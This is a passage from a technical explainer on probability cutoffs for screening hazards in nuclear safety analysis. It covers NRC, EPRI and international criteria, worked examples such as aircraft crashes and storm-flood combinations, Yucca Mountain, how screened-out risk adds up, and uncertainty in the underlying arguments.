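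Regulators adopted numerical cutoffs gradually. The AEC published a list of example accidents in 1966, and the NRC issued its first full review plan in 1975. For hazards near a plant, such as explosions and aircraft, the plan set the one-in-ten-million cutoff described earlier. It also allowed an estimate of about one in a million if the analyst had used conservative assumptions and could give good reasons why the realistic figure was lower. This second option relies on the assumptions overstating the probability by about a factor of ten, which cannot be confirmed from the estimate alone.

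### Listing the hazards

Much of today's screening concerns *external hazards*, such as floods, storms and accidents at neighbouring factories. *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, sets out the method that American plants commonly use. It starts from a catalogue of 68 hazards, about 50 natural and 12 man-made. Analysts at each site add any local hazards the catalogue lacks. Earthquakes and internal fires have separate analyses.

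A catalogue helps analysts remember known hazards, but it can also keep them from looking for others. The NRC guide warns that analysts who begin with a list tend to ask which entries apply to their plant instead of which entries are missing. It tells applicants to start with "a blank sheet of paper" and a team of at least three people. The team works through the plant's systems, asking how each could fail and which failures could lead to a release, and compares its results with existing lists only at the end. This is good advice for a new type of reactor with little operating history. For floods and storms at an existing plant, the catalogue is a sensible place to start, as long as analysts also check for hazards it omits.

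### Screening without an estimate

Analysts first try to remove hazards by argument alone. EPRI accepts any of four grounds:

1. The hazard cannot occur at the site, such as a tsunami in the middle of a continent.
2. It develops so slowly that staff can be highly confident of protecting the plant in time.
3. Its greatest credible intensity is no worse than that of another hazard for which engineers have already designed the plant.
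4. Even at its greatest credible intensity, it cannot damage any equipment needed to shut the plant down safely.

Analysts often screen out events because of distance. For example, an explosion too far away to damage the plant meets the fourth test. Screening out an event because it develops slowly depends on the plant's preparations as well as the event's speed. A river that takes three days to rise gives staff enough time to put up flood barriers only if the barriers are on site and somebody has practised installing them.

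The third ground works only if both hazards affect the same equipment in the same way. A roof designed for heavy volcanic ash may bear the weight of snow, but snow can also block the air intakes of the backup generators. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2019 survey, *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants*, discusses a related rule that lets analysts drop a hazard already included in the definition of another. Recent American applicants use that rule mainly to group similar hazards and do not rely on it alone.

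The word "credible" still appears in the third and fourth grounds. For some hazards, physics helps to set a maximum. According to the survey, the record rainfall rate is over 1,800 millimetres an hour for one minute but only about 400 for a storm lasting close to an hour, and the height of the dykes can limit the depth of a river. For others, such as earthquakes in active regions, there is no useful physical maximum. A European research project reviewed in the survey concluded that analysts must then define the greatest credible intensity by how rarely events exceed it, perhaps once in 10 million to 100 million years. An argument that appears to need no probability can therefore depend on a probability cutoff.

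Analysts also have to consider combinations of hazards, such as a hurricane that brings wind, flooding and a loss of outside power together. EPRI has them do this for the hazards that survive individual screening. This saves work, but it can miss a hazard that is harmless on its own, such as fallen leaves, which can block the drains during a record storm.

### Comparing a bounding estimate with the criterion

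If argument does not remove a hazard, analysts make a *bounding estimate*, which deliberately errs on the high side. They drop the hazard if even this estimate meets the criterion. The review plan and EPRI count different things:

| Criterion | Quantity | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| NRC review plan, realistic estimate | Release above the dose guidelines | 1 in 10 million per year |
| NRC review plan, conservative estimate with supporting reasons | Release above the dose guidelines | About 1 in 1 million per year |
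| EPRI | Core damage caused by the hazard | 1 in 1 million per year |
| EPRI, alternative | The hazard itself, and the chance of core damage if it occurs | 1 in 100,000 per year, and 1 in 10 |

A core damage criterion ten times looser than a release criterion is reasonable if the containment prevents a large release in nine out of ten accidents. It is too loose for a hazard that damages the core and breaks the containment at the same time. EPRI also acknowledges that a criterion based on core damage can understate threats to spent fuel, which a plant stores outside the reactor.

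EPRI's alternative gives the same limit as its main criterion, because 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 10 is one in a million. The first figure is a frequency and the second is a probability per event, with no time unit. (The Nuclear Energy Agency survey mistakenly gives the second as "per year" when it describes the equivalent American standard.)

The alternative is easy to misuse. Suppose floods above a plant's design level occur once in 125,000 years, and one that is slightly too high has a 5% chance of damaging the core. Multiplying the two gives 4 in 10 million per year, which passes. But suppose also that a quarter of these floods rise above the wall around the emergency generators and make core damage almost certain. The calculation is then:

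(0.000006 × 0.05) + (0.000002 × 1) = 0.0000023 per year

That is more than twice the limit. The chance of core damage must be averaged over every flood above the design level, and here that average is 29%, not 5%. Engineers call such a sudden jump in damage a *cliff edge*, and EPRI recommends a lower cutoff wherever a cliff edge is possible. It also warns that its criteria reflect the reactors operating around 2015 and may need adjusting for newer designs.

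The last step is to write down who did the screening, which data and criteria they used, and why they dropped each hazard. EPRI calls this record "a key and sometimes overlooked output". The American standard for risk assessments also requires people to walk around the plant and its surroundings to check that these reasons hold, since a new gas pipeline or chemical store may not appear in the documents. Analysts may need to revisit a decision if the climate or nearby industry changes.

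### A worked example: aircraft

Suppose a plant has an effective area of 0.02 square miles and lies under an airway ten miles wide that carries 400 airliners a day. Pilots of light aircraft also make 20,000 take-offs and landings a year at an airfield nearby. The formula for airways, with the NRC staff's crash rate, gives the frequency of airliner impacts:

0.0000000004 × 146,000 × 0.02 / 10 = about 1.2 in 10 million per year

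For the airfield, assume that each take-off or landing has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a crash in any given square mile at the plant's distance:

0.00000001 × 20,000 × 0.02 = 4 in a million per year

A first bounding estimate treats every impact as causing a release above the dose guidelines. The total frequency is 4.1 in a million per year, 41 times the review plan's realistic cutoff, so the hazard stays in the analysis.

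A second estimate allows for the strength of the building. If 32% of airliners get through the concrete, as the NRC assumed for spent fuel pools, their share falls to 3.7 in 100 million. If one light aircraft in 1,000 does enough damage, light aircraft add 0.4 in 100 million. The total of 4.1 in 100 million is below the cutoff, so the analyst can drop the hazard. If every release involves core damage, the hazard also meets EPRI's alternative criterion, because impacts are rarer than 1 in 100,000 per year and about 1 in 100 of them does serious damage.

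Light aircraft account for 97% of the impacts, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that only one in 1,000 does enough damage. If one in 60 did, the total would be just above the cutoff. A reviewer should therefore look at the evidence for that assumption before checking the flight counts, which are much easier to verify.

### Event categories for advanced reactors

American designers of reactors not cooled by ordinary water can follow a different method, NEI 18-04, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and endorsed by the NRC. Southern Company, which led the project behind the method, explains how it works in *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* (2019). Core damage frequency suits water-cooled reactors, so the method instead uses accident sequences and the doses they would cause.

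| Category | Mean frequency per plant-year |
|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more |
| Design basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 5 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 |

Before assigning a category, analysts group sequences that begin in a similar way and lead to a similar outcome, and add up their frequencies. This makes it harder to get an accident below the lower bound by describing it as many separate ones. Counting frequency per plant instead of per reactor also makes accidents harder to screen out. If each of a plant's six small reactors has a one in ten million chance per year of a particular accident, the plant's frequency is six in ten million per year, which is above the lower bound.

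The lower bound is stricter than it looks because it applies to the 95th percentile of the estimated frequency, which the true frequency has only a 5% chance of exceeding. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 95th percentile ten times the median, then the 95th percentile is about 3.8 times the mean. In that case, a group of sequences falls below the bound only if its mean frequency is less than about 1.3 in 10 million.

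Groups below the bound stay in the PRA. Analysts use them to check for cliff edges and to judge whether the plant has enough independent layers of protection. For each design basis event, designers must also analyse a harsher version in which only the equipment with the highest safety classification works. The 95th percentile of the resulting dose must meet the limit for people at the edge of the site. This requirement derives from the 1962 siting rule.

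The method is hardest to apply to external hazards. Grabaskas, Chen and Denning (2022), in *The Regulatory Treatment of Low Frequency External Events*, tried it on a simplified earthquake analysis. No historical records link the frequency of an earthquake to its strength at 5 in 10 million per year. Earthquakes that rare may also be strong enough to disable nearly every system, so the accident is almost as frequent as the earthquake. The events analysts have to consider then depend largely on the uncertainty about the earthquake. A hazard with a very low median frequency can exceed the cutoff because its 95th percentile is so high, and a cliff edge in this range could force a redesign or rule out a site.

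An existing NRC test has been explored as a supplement to a probability cutoff. It requires engineers to be 95% confident that an accident sequence has at most a 5% chance of occurring in an earthquake 1.67 times as strong as the one in the design basis. NRC staff had proposed a factor of 2, and EPRI had proposed 1.5. The factor is as much a matter of judgment as a probability cutoff, but the test starts from an earthquake for which there is better evidence. The test does not give the frequency of the accident, so it cannot show that the accident is rarer than a given cutoff.

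### What changed in 2026

The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) added a voluntary licensing route, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April and is open to reactors of any type. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing-basis events*, the section on choosing events, requires applicants to consider event sequences ranging from "anticipated" to "very unlikely", but it gives no frequencies for either. The eCFR's *Analysis requirements* also requires them to have a way to identify the sequences that matter most for public safety, and to carry out a PRA or another systematic risk evaluation and update it at least every five years.

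Campbell (2026), in the law firm commentary *Navigating Nuclear*, points out that applicants propose their own measures of risk. The NRC's endorsement of NEI 18-04 covers only the older licensing routes, though the staff may extend it. An applicant under Part 53 who wants to use a cutoff of 5 in 10 million per year should therefore expect to justify it.

The NRC guide, issued the same month as the rule, tells applicants who do not use NEI 18-04 to put every sequence they identify into a category and eliminate none. They may still screen out initiating events if they give a technical reason that accounts for uncertainty. This moves the screening to an earlier step and makes the list of initiating events more important, because a sequence cannot enter the analysis if the event that starts it is not on the list.

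In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor rules, including the siting rule. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC chairman hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A separate new rule lets companies support an application with data from federal demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that these companies must identify any differences in site and hazards that could affect safety. A hazard that did not matter at the demonstration site may therefore need screening again.

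### Other countries

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* allow designers to leave a natural hazard out of the design basis if a conservative estimate puts its frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. For faults inside the plant, the threshold is about 1 in 100,000 per year. Analysts can exclude a type of hazard from the analysis on frequency alone only if its total frequency is demonstrably below 1 in 10 million per year. A flood expected once in a million years is therefore outside the design basis but still needs analysis.

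The Nuclear Energy Agency survey found that criteria for dropping a hazard from a risk assessment vary widely elsewhere. The table lists criteria from the survey, with the British figure added.

| Country or body | Quantity | Cutoff per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, industry standard | Core damage caused by the hazard | 1 in 1 million |
| United States, older report for the NRC | Core damage caused by the hazard | 1 in 10 million |
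| European research project | Fuel damage caused by the event | 1 in 10 million |
| Canada, existing reactors | Large release caused by the hazard | 1 in 10 million |
| Britain | The hazard itself | 1 in 10 million |
| Switzerland | Core or fuel damage caused by the hazard | 1 in 1 billion |

An analyst in Switzerland may therefore have to keep a hazard that an American analyst could drop with a thousandfold margin. The British cutoff is also stricter than the Canadian one, although the numbers are the same, because many hazards that occur never lead to a large release. Some countries have no general cutoff. German rules mostly specify how designers must deal with each hazard, such as the crash of a Phantom fighter jet. In Finland, designers must still consider external events rarer than 1 in 100,000 per year, but in a category outside the design basis.

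Many of the documents in the survey give a cutoff without a reason for it. Most also don't state whether it applies to the mean, the median or an upper bound. With the same spread of uncertainty as in the NEI 18-04 example, the mean is about 2.7 times the median, so a hazard could pass or fail depending on which one the analyst used.

The survey also suggests an argument for a universal cutoff. Risk assessments leave out pandemics, wars and large asteroid strikes, some of which are more likely than the rarest accidents they include, so leaving out those accidents too would avoid a biased result. This argument is weak because, as Kent argued against the asteroid test, a natural risk does not justify an artificial one. A better use of the comparison would be to ask whether a pandemic could leave a plant without enough staff, a reactor hazard that a screening team could examine.

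### Yucca Mountain

A small difference in an estimated probability can determine whether an event is screened out, as happened with the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Federal rules excluded any event with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring per year. Several small volcanoes lie near the site, and the youngest erupted roughly 80,000 years ago. The Department of Energy asked a panel of ten experts to estimate the chance that rising magma would cut through the repository. The mean estimate it later used was about 1.6 in 100 million per year, so it kept this event in the analysis.

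Over the 10,000 years the rules originally covered, that is a chance of about 1 in 6,300, compared with 1 in 10,000 at the cutoff. If the estimate had been 40% lower, the department would have had to leave the volcano out. In the department's assessment for its 2002 recommendation of the site, volcanic activity accounted for nearly all of the small radiation dose it expected people nearby to receive in the first 10,000 years.

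If the estimate falls from 1.01 to 0.99 in 100 million, the expected harm from the volcano falls by only 2%, but the cutoff reduces its contribution to the calculated risk to zero. No expert can estimate the chance of an eruption to within 2%. The panel's 90% range ran from roughly 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 20 million per year, and the cutoff is well inside that range. With a range that wide, the median can be much lower than the mean, so an analyst who used the median might have excluded the volcano on the same evidence.

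Whether an event is screened out also depends on how it is defined. Magma could flood the tunnels without reaching the surface, or it could erupt and carry waste into the air. If each happened in half of all cases, an analyst who treated them as separate events would give each a probability of 0.8 in 100 million and screen out both. The NRC's rule for the site guards against this by applying the cutoff to a whole class of events with a common natural cause. Magma would also be less likely to hit a smaller repository, so a change in layout could lower the estimate without any new evidence about volcanoes.

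Whether analysts had to consider the volcano also depended on the purpose of the assessment. When they checked whether the undisturbed repository would protect groundwater, the rules required them to leave out events less likely than 1 in 100,000 per year, a cutoff a thousand times higher than the general one, and this excluded the volcano. In 2008 EPA extended the period covered by the safety standard to a million years but kept the general annual cutoff for most events. An event just below that cutoff has almost a 1% chance of occurring over a million years. EPA therefore required the department to consider certain processes, including volcanic activity and earthquakes, over the whole period.

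## Adding up the risk of everything screened out

Analysts compare hazards with a cutoff one at a time, so every hazard can pass while the total left out is large. If an analyst drops N hazards and each has a frequency just below a cutoff c, together they can come to almost:

N × c

Adding up the annual frequencies of the screened-out hazards gives the expected number of events per year, whether or not the hazards are independent. The chance of at least one event in a year cannot be higher than this sum, and the two are nearly equal if the hazards are independent and the sum is small.

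### Fifty reactor hazards

EPRI's catalogue has 68 external hazards, so an analyst could plausibly drop 50 of them at one plant. An older report for the NRC let analysts drop a hazard if it would cause core damage less than once in 10 million years. Fifty hazards just under that limit could add up to a core damage frequency of almost 5 in a million per year.

Whether that is a lot depends on the plant. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026) report in *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV* that the AP1000, a recent reactor made by their employer Westinghouse, has a total core damage frequency of about 2.2 in a million per year. The 50 omitted hazards could therefore add more than twice the risk of everything in the analysis. At an older plant with a total of 5 in 100,000, the same hazards would add at most 10%. But under the American industry's usual cutoff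 of one in a million, 50 hazards could add up to 5 in 100,000, doubling the older plant's total.

These figures are upper limits, because most hazards that analysts screen out are far below the cutoff. If the 50 frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one in a trillion and one in 10 million per year, they would add up to about 4 in 10 million, a fifth of the AP1000's total. The ten most frequent hazards would account for 90% of that sum. An analyst estimating the total risk from screened-out hazards can therefore concentrate on the few nearest the cutoff.

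### Hundreds of chemicals

The same arithmetic applies to chemicals, except that one person can be exposed to all of them at once. If 200 substances each posed a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million to everyone in the United States, each person's total risk would be 1 in 5,000, twice the upper end of the range that EPA generally accepts at hazardous waste sites. Across 330 million people, the expected toll would be 66,000 cancers over a lifetime, or about 940 a year.

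The true number would probably be much lower, because the 200 substances are very unlikely to all be as potent as their upper bounds allow. Adding the bounds is still a useful first test. If the sum is small, the regulator can stop there. Otherwise, the next step is to add realistic estimates instead.

Since the 1996 reform, American law has required this kind of addition for pesticides that harm the body in the same way. Suppose two pesticides act on the same enzyme, and the safe daily amounts are 10 micrograms of one and 2 micrograms of the other. Someone who consumes 6 micrograms of the first and 1.2 of the second is at 60% of each limit, so each pesticide passes separately, but together they amount to 120% of a safe dose.

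The requirement is expensive because EPA has to find out how each pesticide causes harm and how often people are exposed to several at once. It also leaves a gap, since 200 carcinogens that act in 200 different ways could each meet a one-in-a-million standard without EPA having to assess them together.

### Dividing one event into ten

The number of hazards, N, depends partly on how the analyst describes them. A type of pipe break with a frequency of 8 in 10 million per year is well above a cutoff of one in 10 million per year. If the analyst divides the pipe into ten equal sections and treats a break in each as a separate event, each event has a frequency of 8 in 100 million per year and is screened out, even though the pipe is just as likely to break.

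This can easily happen without any intent to mislead. Fiely and colleagues estimated how often a meteorite would land close enough to damage a nuclear plant. They divided meteorites into 17 bands by size, because larger ones do damage over a wider area. Their cutoff, which they derived from NRC guidance for very safe plants, was 1 in 100 million per year. Only the band for meteorites 25 to 50 metres across exceeds it, at 3.1 in 100 million. The other 16 bands are each below the cutoff but together come to about 3.5 in 100 million. Splitting the 25 to 50 metre band into four equally likely parts would bring every band under the cutoff. Fiely and colleagues correctly added the bands together, found a total of more than 6 in 100 million, and concluded that meteorites could not be dropped without further analysis.

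The main defence against splitting is to combine similar events before comparing them with the cutoff. The current American guidance on risk assessments, NRC's *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, has analysts group initiating events that require a similar response from the plant's systems. But it lets them screen either single events or groups, so grouping prevents splitting only if they do it before screening. NEI 18-04 and the NRC's rule for Yucca Mountain go further and apply the cutoff to whole families of sequences or events.

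Grouping events also takes judgment. Groups that are too narrow again allow a risk to be split into pieces small enough to screen out. In a group that is too broad, one serious event can keep dozens of trivial ones in the analysis, and the analyst has to model them all as if they were as demanding as the worst one.

Computer models of reactor accidents need a different defence. A model may generate millions of combinations of equipment failures, and the software discards those below a *truncation limit* to keep the calculation manageable. The NRC does not prescribe a number for this limit, but analysts must set it low enough that lowering it further barely changes the plant's total frequency. For example, a limit of one in a billion might give a total of 1.6 in a million per year, while limits of one in 10 billion, one in 100 billion and one in a trillion give 2.0, 2.15 and 2.17. The first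 limit would discard about a quarter of the risk, and the third only about 1%. This test addresses the problem of summed cutoffs because it judges a cutoff by how much it removes from the total.

### Storm, flood and loss of the grid

Adding up the risks of individual hazards still misses the harm they do in combination. A plant can run on backup generators if it loses grid power, or on the grid if its generators flood, but a coastal storm can cause both failures at once.

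Taekema and Brinkman (2019), in *Assessing Combinations of Hazards in a Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, give formulas for the frequency with which hazard B strikes before a plant has recovered from hazard A. Both authors worked at NRG, a Dutch nuclear company. If the hazards are independent, the frequency is:

F(A) × F(B) × T / 8,760

Here F is the yearly frequency of each hazard, T is the number of hours the plant needs to recover from A, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. If A makes B more likely, the formula is:

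F(A) × P(B given A)

A storm might cut off a nuclear plant's grid power once in 1,000 years, and a flood might disable its generators once in 10,000 years. If the storm alone led to core damage in 1 case in 10,000, and the flood alone in 1 case in 1,000, each hazard would have a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 million per year, a tenth of the usual American cutoff. If the two hazards were independent and the plant needed a week to recover, they would coincide about twice in a billion years.

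But storms cause floods. If 5% of these storms bring such a flood, the combination occurs once in 20,000 years, about 26,000 times more often than the independent formula gives. If core damage follows in one case in ten, its frequency is 5 in a million per year, five times the cutoff. The analysis of the flood alone was wrong to assume that the grid would be available, because half of these floods arrive with a storm that has cut it off.

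The formulas also show which hazards analysts can safely leave out of combinations after screening them out individually. A combination can't be more frequent than the rarer of its two hazards, so if analysts dropped a hazard because it almost never occurs, any combination that includes it also falls below the same cutoff. Taekema and Brinkman advise reconsidering hazards that analysts dropped because the plant could withstand them or because they rarely led to core damage. For example, a structure may withstand a falling container, but not a falling container in an extreme wind.

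They applied the method to the High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands. Six hazards had survived individual screening. They restored extreme rain and extreme snow, which earlier analysts had dropped because the reactor could withstand them, and examined every ordered pair of the eight hazards. Order matters because a strong wind can lead to flooding inside the plant, but flooding cannot cause a wind. For independent pairs, they assumed a week's recovery and certain core damage, and used a cutoff of one in a billion per year. Nine of those pairs needed a closer look, and in the end they dropped every pair. (Readers who use the paper should note that it swaps the labels of its last two formulas, which add the chance of core damage.)

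The Petten result depended on cautious assumptions in the earlier single-hazard analysis, which already covered many of the combinations. A plant with a more realistic analysis could not count on the same outcome. The method also combines hazards only in pairs, so an analyst has to treat the loss of the grid as part of the storm to capture all three events in the example above.

The number of combinations grows quickly. EPRI's 68 hazards make 2,278 pairs, ignoring order, and over 50,000 groups of three. *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards* (Choi, Itoi and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting hazards by type before combining them. In its preliminary list for Japanese plants, 25 hazards fall into 16 groups, which reduces 300 pairs to 120. The method keeps some hazards that would be screened out if they occurred alone. For example, a chemical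 release near the site may not damage the reactor, but it could stop staff from reaching equipment after an earthquake. Later stages of screening consider damage left over from the first hazard, the plant's response and delays in recovery, but these stages have so far been described only in outline.

### How much very rare hazards add

Whether the screened-out risk matters depends on how much of a plant's risk comes from rare events. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation paid for a study of this question, Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Underpinning the UK Nuclear Design Basis Criterion for Naturally Occurring External Hazards* (2020). The consultants modelled earthquakes, floods and lightning at a pressurised water reactor, using earthquake estimates for the Hinkley Point C site.

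In the main calculation, the core damage frequency was 2.5 in a million per year from earthquakes, 2.7 in a million from floods and 2.5 in 10 billion from lightning. About 98% of the flood risk came from floods rarer than once in 100,000 years. Floods above 10 metres, expected about once in 430,000 years, alone accounted for 86% of the flood risk, because the consultants assumed that no equipment would survive them. Earthquakes rarer than once in 100,000 years also accounted for most of the earthquake risk, except when the consultants assumed a weaker plant.

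In that exception, several important systems were assumed to have a 2% chance of failing in the earthquake the plant was designed for. The core damage frequency rose tenfold, and 55% of it came from earthquakes expected between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years. So the share of risk from events rarer than a given frequency depends on the plant's strength as well as on the hazard. Frazer-Nash Consultancy concluded that Britain's design basis for natural hazards, one in 10,000 per year, is reasonable if regulators give equal attention to safety margins and to sudden jumps in damage just beyond it.

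The study gives anyone choosing a cutoff a strong reason not to drop natural hazards merely because they are rarer than one in 100,000 per year. At this plant, that would remove nearly all the flood risk from the analysis. British rules avoid this by keeping such hazards in the analysis even though they are outside the design basis. The exact shares are less reliable, because the models were simplified and many of their probabilities came from other studies and from judgment. The models also assumed that an earthquake affects different systems independently, which could understate the chance that several fail together.

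### A cutoff relative to the plant's own risk

One remedy is to lower the cutoff for safer plants. Under NRC guidance, analysts should adjust the usual cutoff of 1 in a million per year for new designs with a much lower baseline risk, but the guidance gives no formula. Its example is a plant where accidents that begin with internal failures, such as a broken pipe, cause core damage less than once in a million years. Fiely and colleagues interpret the usual cutoff as 1% of 1 in 10,000 per year, the highest total frequency at which plants can still use certain risk-based rules. Applying the same 1% to a plant where internal failures cause core damage once in a million years gives a cutoff of 1 in 100 million per year.

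The International Atomic Energy Agency also recommends setting the cutoff as a percentage of the plant's risk, but does not specify the percentage. For connected hazards, one of its tests is ten times stricter, because equipment designed to survive each hazard separately may not survive both together.

Fiely and colleagues object that a relative cutoff requires more analysis for safer plants. A solar flare as damaging as any on record is equally likely at an old plant and a new one, but it has to be analysed in detail only for the new one. Their rough estimate starts with solar storms stronger than the one of March 1989, which occur about once in 50 years. If every such storm cuts off grid power and one in a million of them then leads to core damage, the core damage frequency is 2 in 100 million per year, which is above the new plant's cutoff.

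Flares larger than any observed are harder. There have been none in 400 years of records, so the authors use a standard statistical formula for events that have never happened, which divides one half by the length of the record:

0.5 / 400 = 1 in 800 per year

That number depends more on how long people have observed the sun than on how the sun behaves. Improving it would take a physical model of solar flares, and according to the paper, that work is unlikely to change how anyone designs or runs a reactor.

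Their preferred figures are therefore looser. One option is to set the cutoff at about 1% of the risk from all causes. For the AP1000, that total is 2.2 in a million (0.9 from earthquakes, 0.7 from fires, 0.4 from internal failures and 0.2 from floods), so the cutoff would be about 2 in 100 million, twice the figure they derive from the current guidance. But by their own numbers this would not solve the problem, since the risk is 2.1 in 100 million from solar flares and more than 6 in 100 million from meteorites.

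They also suggest dropping events so destructive that a reactor accident would hardly matter, such as the impact of a meteorite over 1.5 kilometres across. That is sensible for a global catastrophe, but much less so for an event that destroys only the region around the plant, because wind can carry radioactive material to survivors and rescuers would have to work in it.

Westinghouse sells these reactors and has an interest in cheaper analysis, but the objection has some merit. People living near two plants face the same danger from a hazard that causes core damage at the same rate in both. A fixed cutoff therefore makes sense if the purpose of screening is to decide whether the public is safe enough, but producing a reliable total requires a cutoff that shrinks with the total. If a company advertises a core damage frequency of 2.2 in a million, omitting hazards of one in a million each could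 easily make that figure wrong.

A relative cutoff does not limit the sum either. If the cutoff is 1% of the plant's total risk, 50 screened-out hazards could still add up to about half of that total.

### Capping the remainder or reporting it

A cap limits the combined risk of all the omitted hazards. An analyst might allow them 10% of the AP1000's total, or 2.2 in 10 million per year. Shared equally among 50 hazards, that is 4.4 in a billion each, which is stricter than any of the cutoffs Fiely and colleagues discuss. The shares don't have to be equal, though. On the rough estimates above, solar flares and meteorites could together use about 8 in 100 million and leave 14 in 100 million for the other 48, so the analyst could leave out solar flares without a better model of the sun.

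A cap on the total requires a numerical estimate for every omitted hazard, including those analysts would otherwise dismiss by argument alone, and a running account of how much of the allowance is left. A hazard discovered late may exceed what remains. Aircraft regulators avoided this work by dividing their total among an assumed 100 failure conditions, but if an aeroplane has 200 such conditions, its total could be twice the target. A cap would be even harder to apply to chemicals, because several agencies would have to share one allowance.

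Reporting the remainder as part of the total takes less effort, and the NRC's guidance on fires inside a plant already requires it. Analysts divide the buildings into areas and may stop studying an area once its estimated contribution to the plant's fire risk is small enough, but they must still add that contribution to the total. They must also reconsider every area, including those they dropped, when they study fires that spread between areas. The total does not include any risk from areas they excluded by argument alone.

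For the AP1000, this approach would add about 8 in 100 million per year for solar flares and meteorites, raising the total from 2.2 to about 2.3 in a million per year. But screening estimates are deliberately high, so adding many of them to realistic estimates can make minor hazards look more important than they are. Analysts can avoid this by reporting the screened-out risk on a separate line next to the total, with the number of hazards it covers, so that readers can see whether it is 4% of the plant's risk or 200%.

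## Allowing for errors and omissions in the estimate

A total of screened-out risks is only as reliable as the estimates in it. Suppose an analyst puts an accident at 1 in 50 million per year and the cutoff is 1 in 10 million. If the estimate is too low by more than a factor of five, the true risk is above the cutoff.

### What a confidence interval covers

Analysts usually distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers that go into a calculation. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether the calculation represents the world well enough. *Completeness uncertainty* is doubt about whether the analysis omits scenarios that matter.

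The formula for aircraft passing over a reactor, P = C × N × A / w, can be wrong because of its data, its assumptions or what it leaves out. The crash rate C comes from a limited number of accidents, so the true rate could be higher. The formula assumes that aircraft keep to an airway of width w, but Lin (2014) points out in *Insights from the Analyses of Other External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* that most flights now take the shortest route by satellite navigation and do not strictly follow the airways. The formula also leaves out deliberate crashes by pilots.

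A confidence interval normally covers only uncertainty in the parameters. Analysts give each input a range, draw values from the ranges many times and see how much the result varies. They can cover some model uncertainty by running alternative models, but no interval allows for a scenario that nobody put into the calculation. The 95th percentile used in NEI 18-04 also leaves out such scenarios.

The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 shows that a stated uncertainty range can be too narrow. The study, also known as the Rasmussen report or WASH-1400, estimated how often American reactors would melt down and what harm would follow, with an uncertainty of a factor of five. The NRC then appointed seven specialists to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) were certain that the range was too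 small, but they could not tell whether the estimated frequency of a core melt was too high or too low.

Some errors raised the estimate, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, while others lowered it, such as a poor treatment of single causes that disable several systems at once. To estimate how often a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency, the study team took the geometric mean of an upper and a lower bound that were a factor of a million apart. The result was a thousandth of the upper bound. The reviewers thought the lower bound was irrelevant.

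Defenders of the study disputed much of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article on the same study, reports EPRI's milder view that the ranges were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so. A mean that is too high keeps harmless events in an analysis, while a range that is too narrow can lead an analyst to drop an event whose true frequency is above the cutoff.

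### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to account for doubts that an interval omits. They start from the fact that a risk calculation gives the probability of an event assuming the argument behind the calculation is sound.

Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. X can happen either when A is true or when it is false, and the two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

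P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. Suppose also that the catastrophe would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the argument were unsound. Then:

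P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 = about 0.000001

That is one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The table applies the same two doubts to other estimates.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Overall probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 in 10,000 | 1% higher |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 million | Twice as high |
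| 1 in 10 million | 1.1 in 1 million | 11 times as high |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times as high |
| Impossible | 1 in 1 million | No longer zero |

An argument with these doubts cannot show that a risk is below one in a million, so by itself it cannot show that the risk meets the NRC's cutoff of one in 10 million. Lowering the estimate below one in a million adds almost nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who put the probability that a collider would make a disastrous black hole below 1 in 10^40, which is practically the same as calling it impossible.

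When an estimate is as low as one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it tends to raise the probability, because almost any figure that might replace the estimate is higher. Doubt about a moderate estimate could just as easily lower the probability as raise it.

Evidence about how often arguments fail is patchy. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. Neither figure applies directly to a reactor analysis, which experts check more closely than most papers but which has far more steps. In a calculation with 30 steps, such as one of the collider reviews, a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

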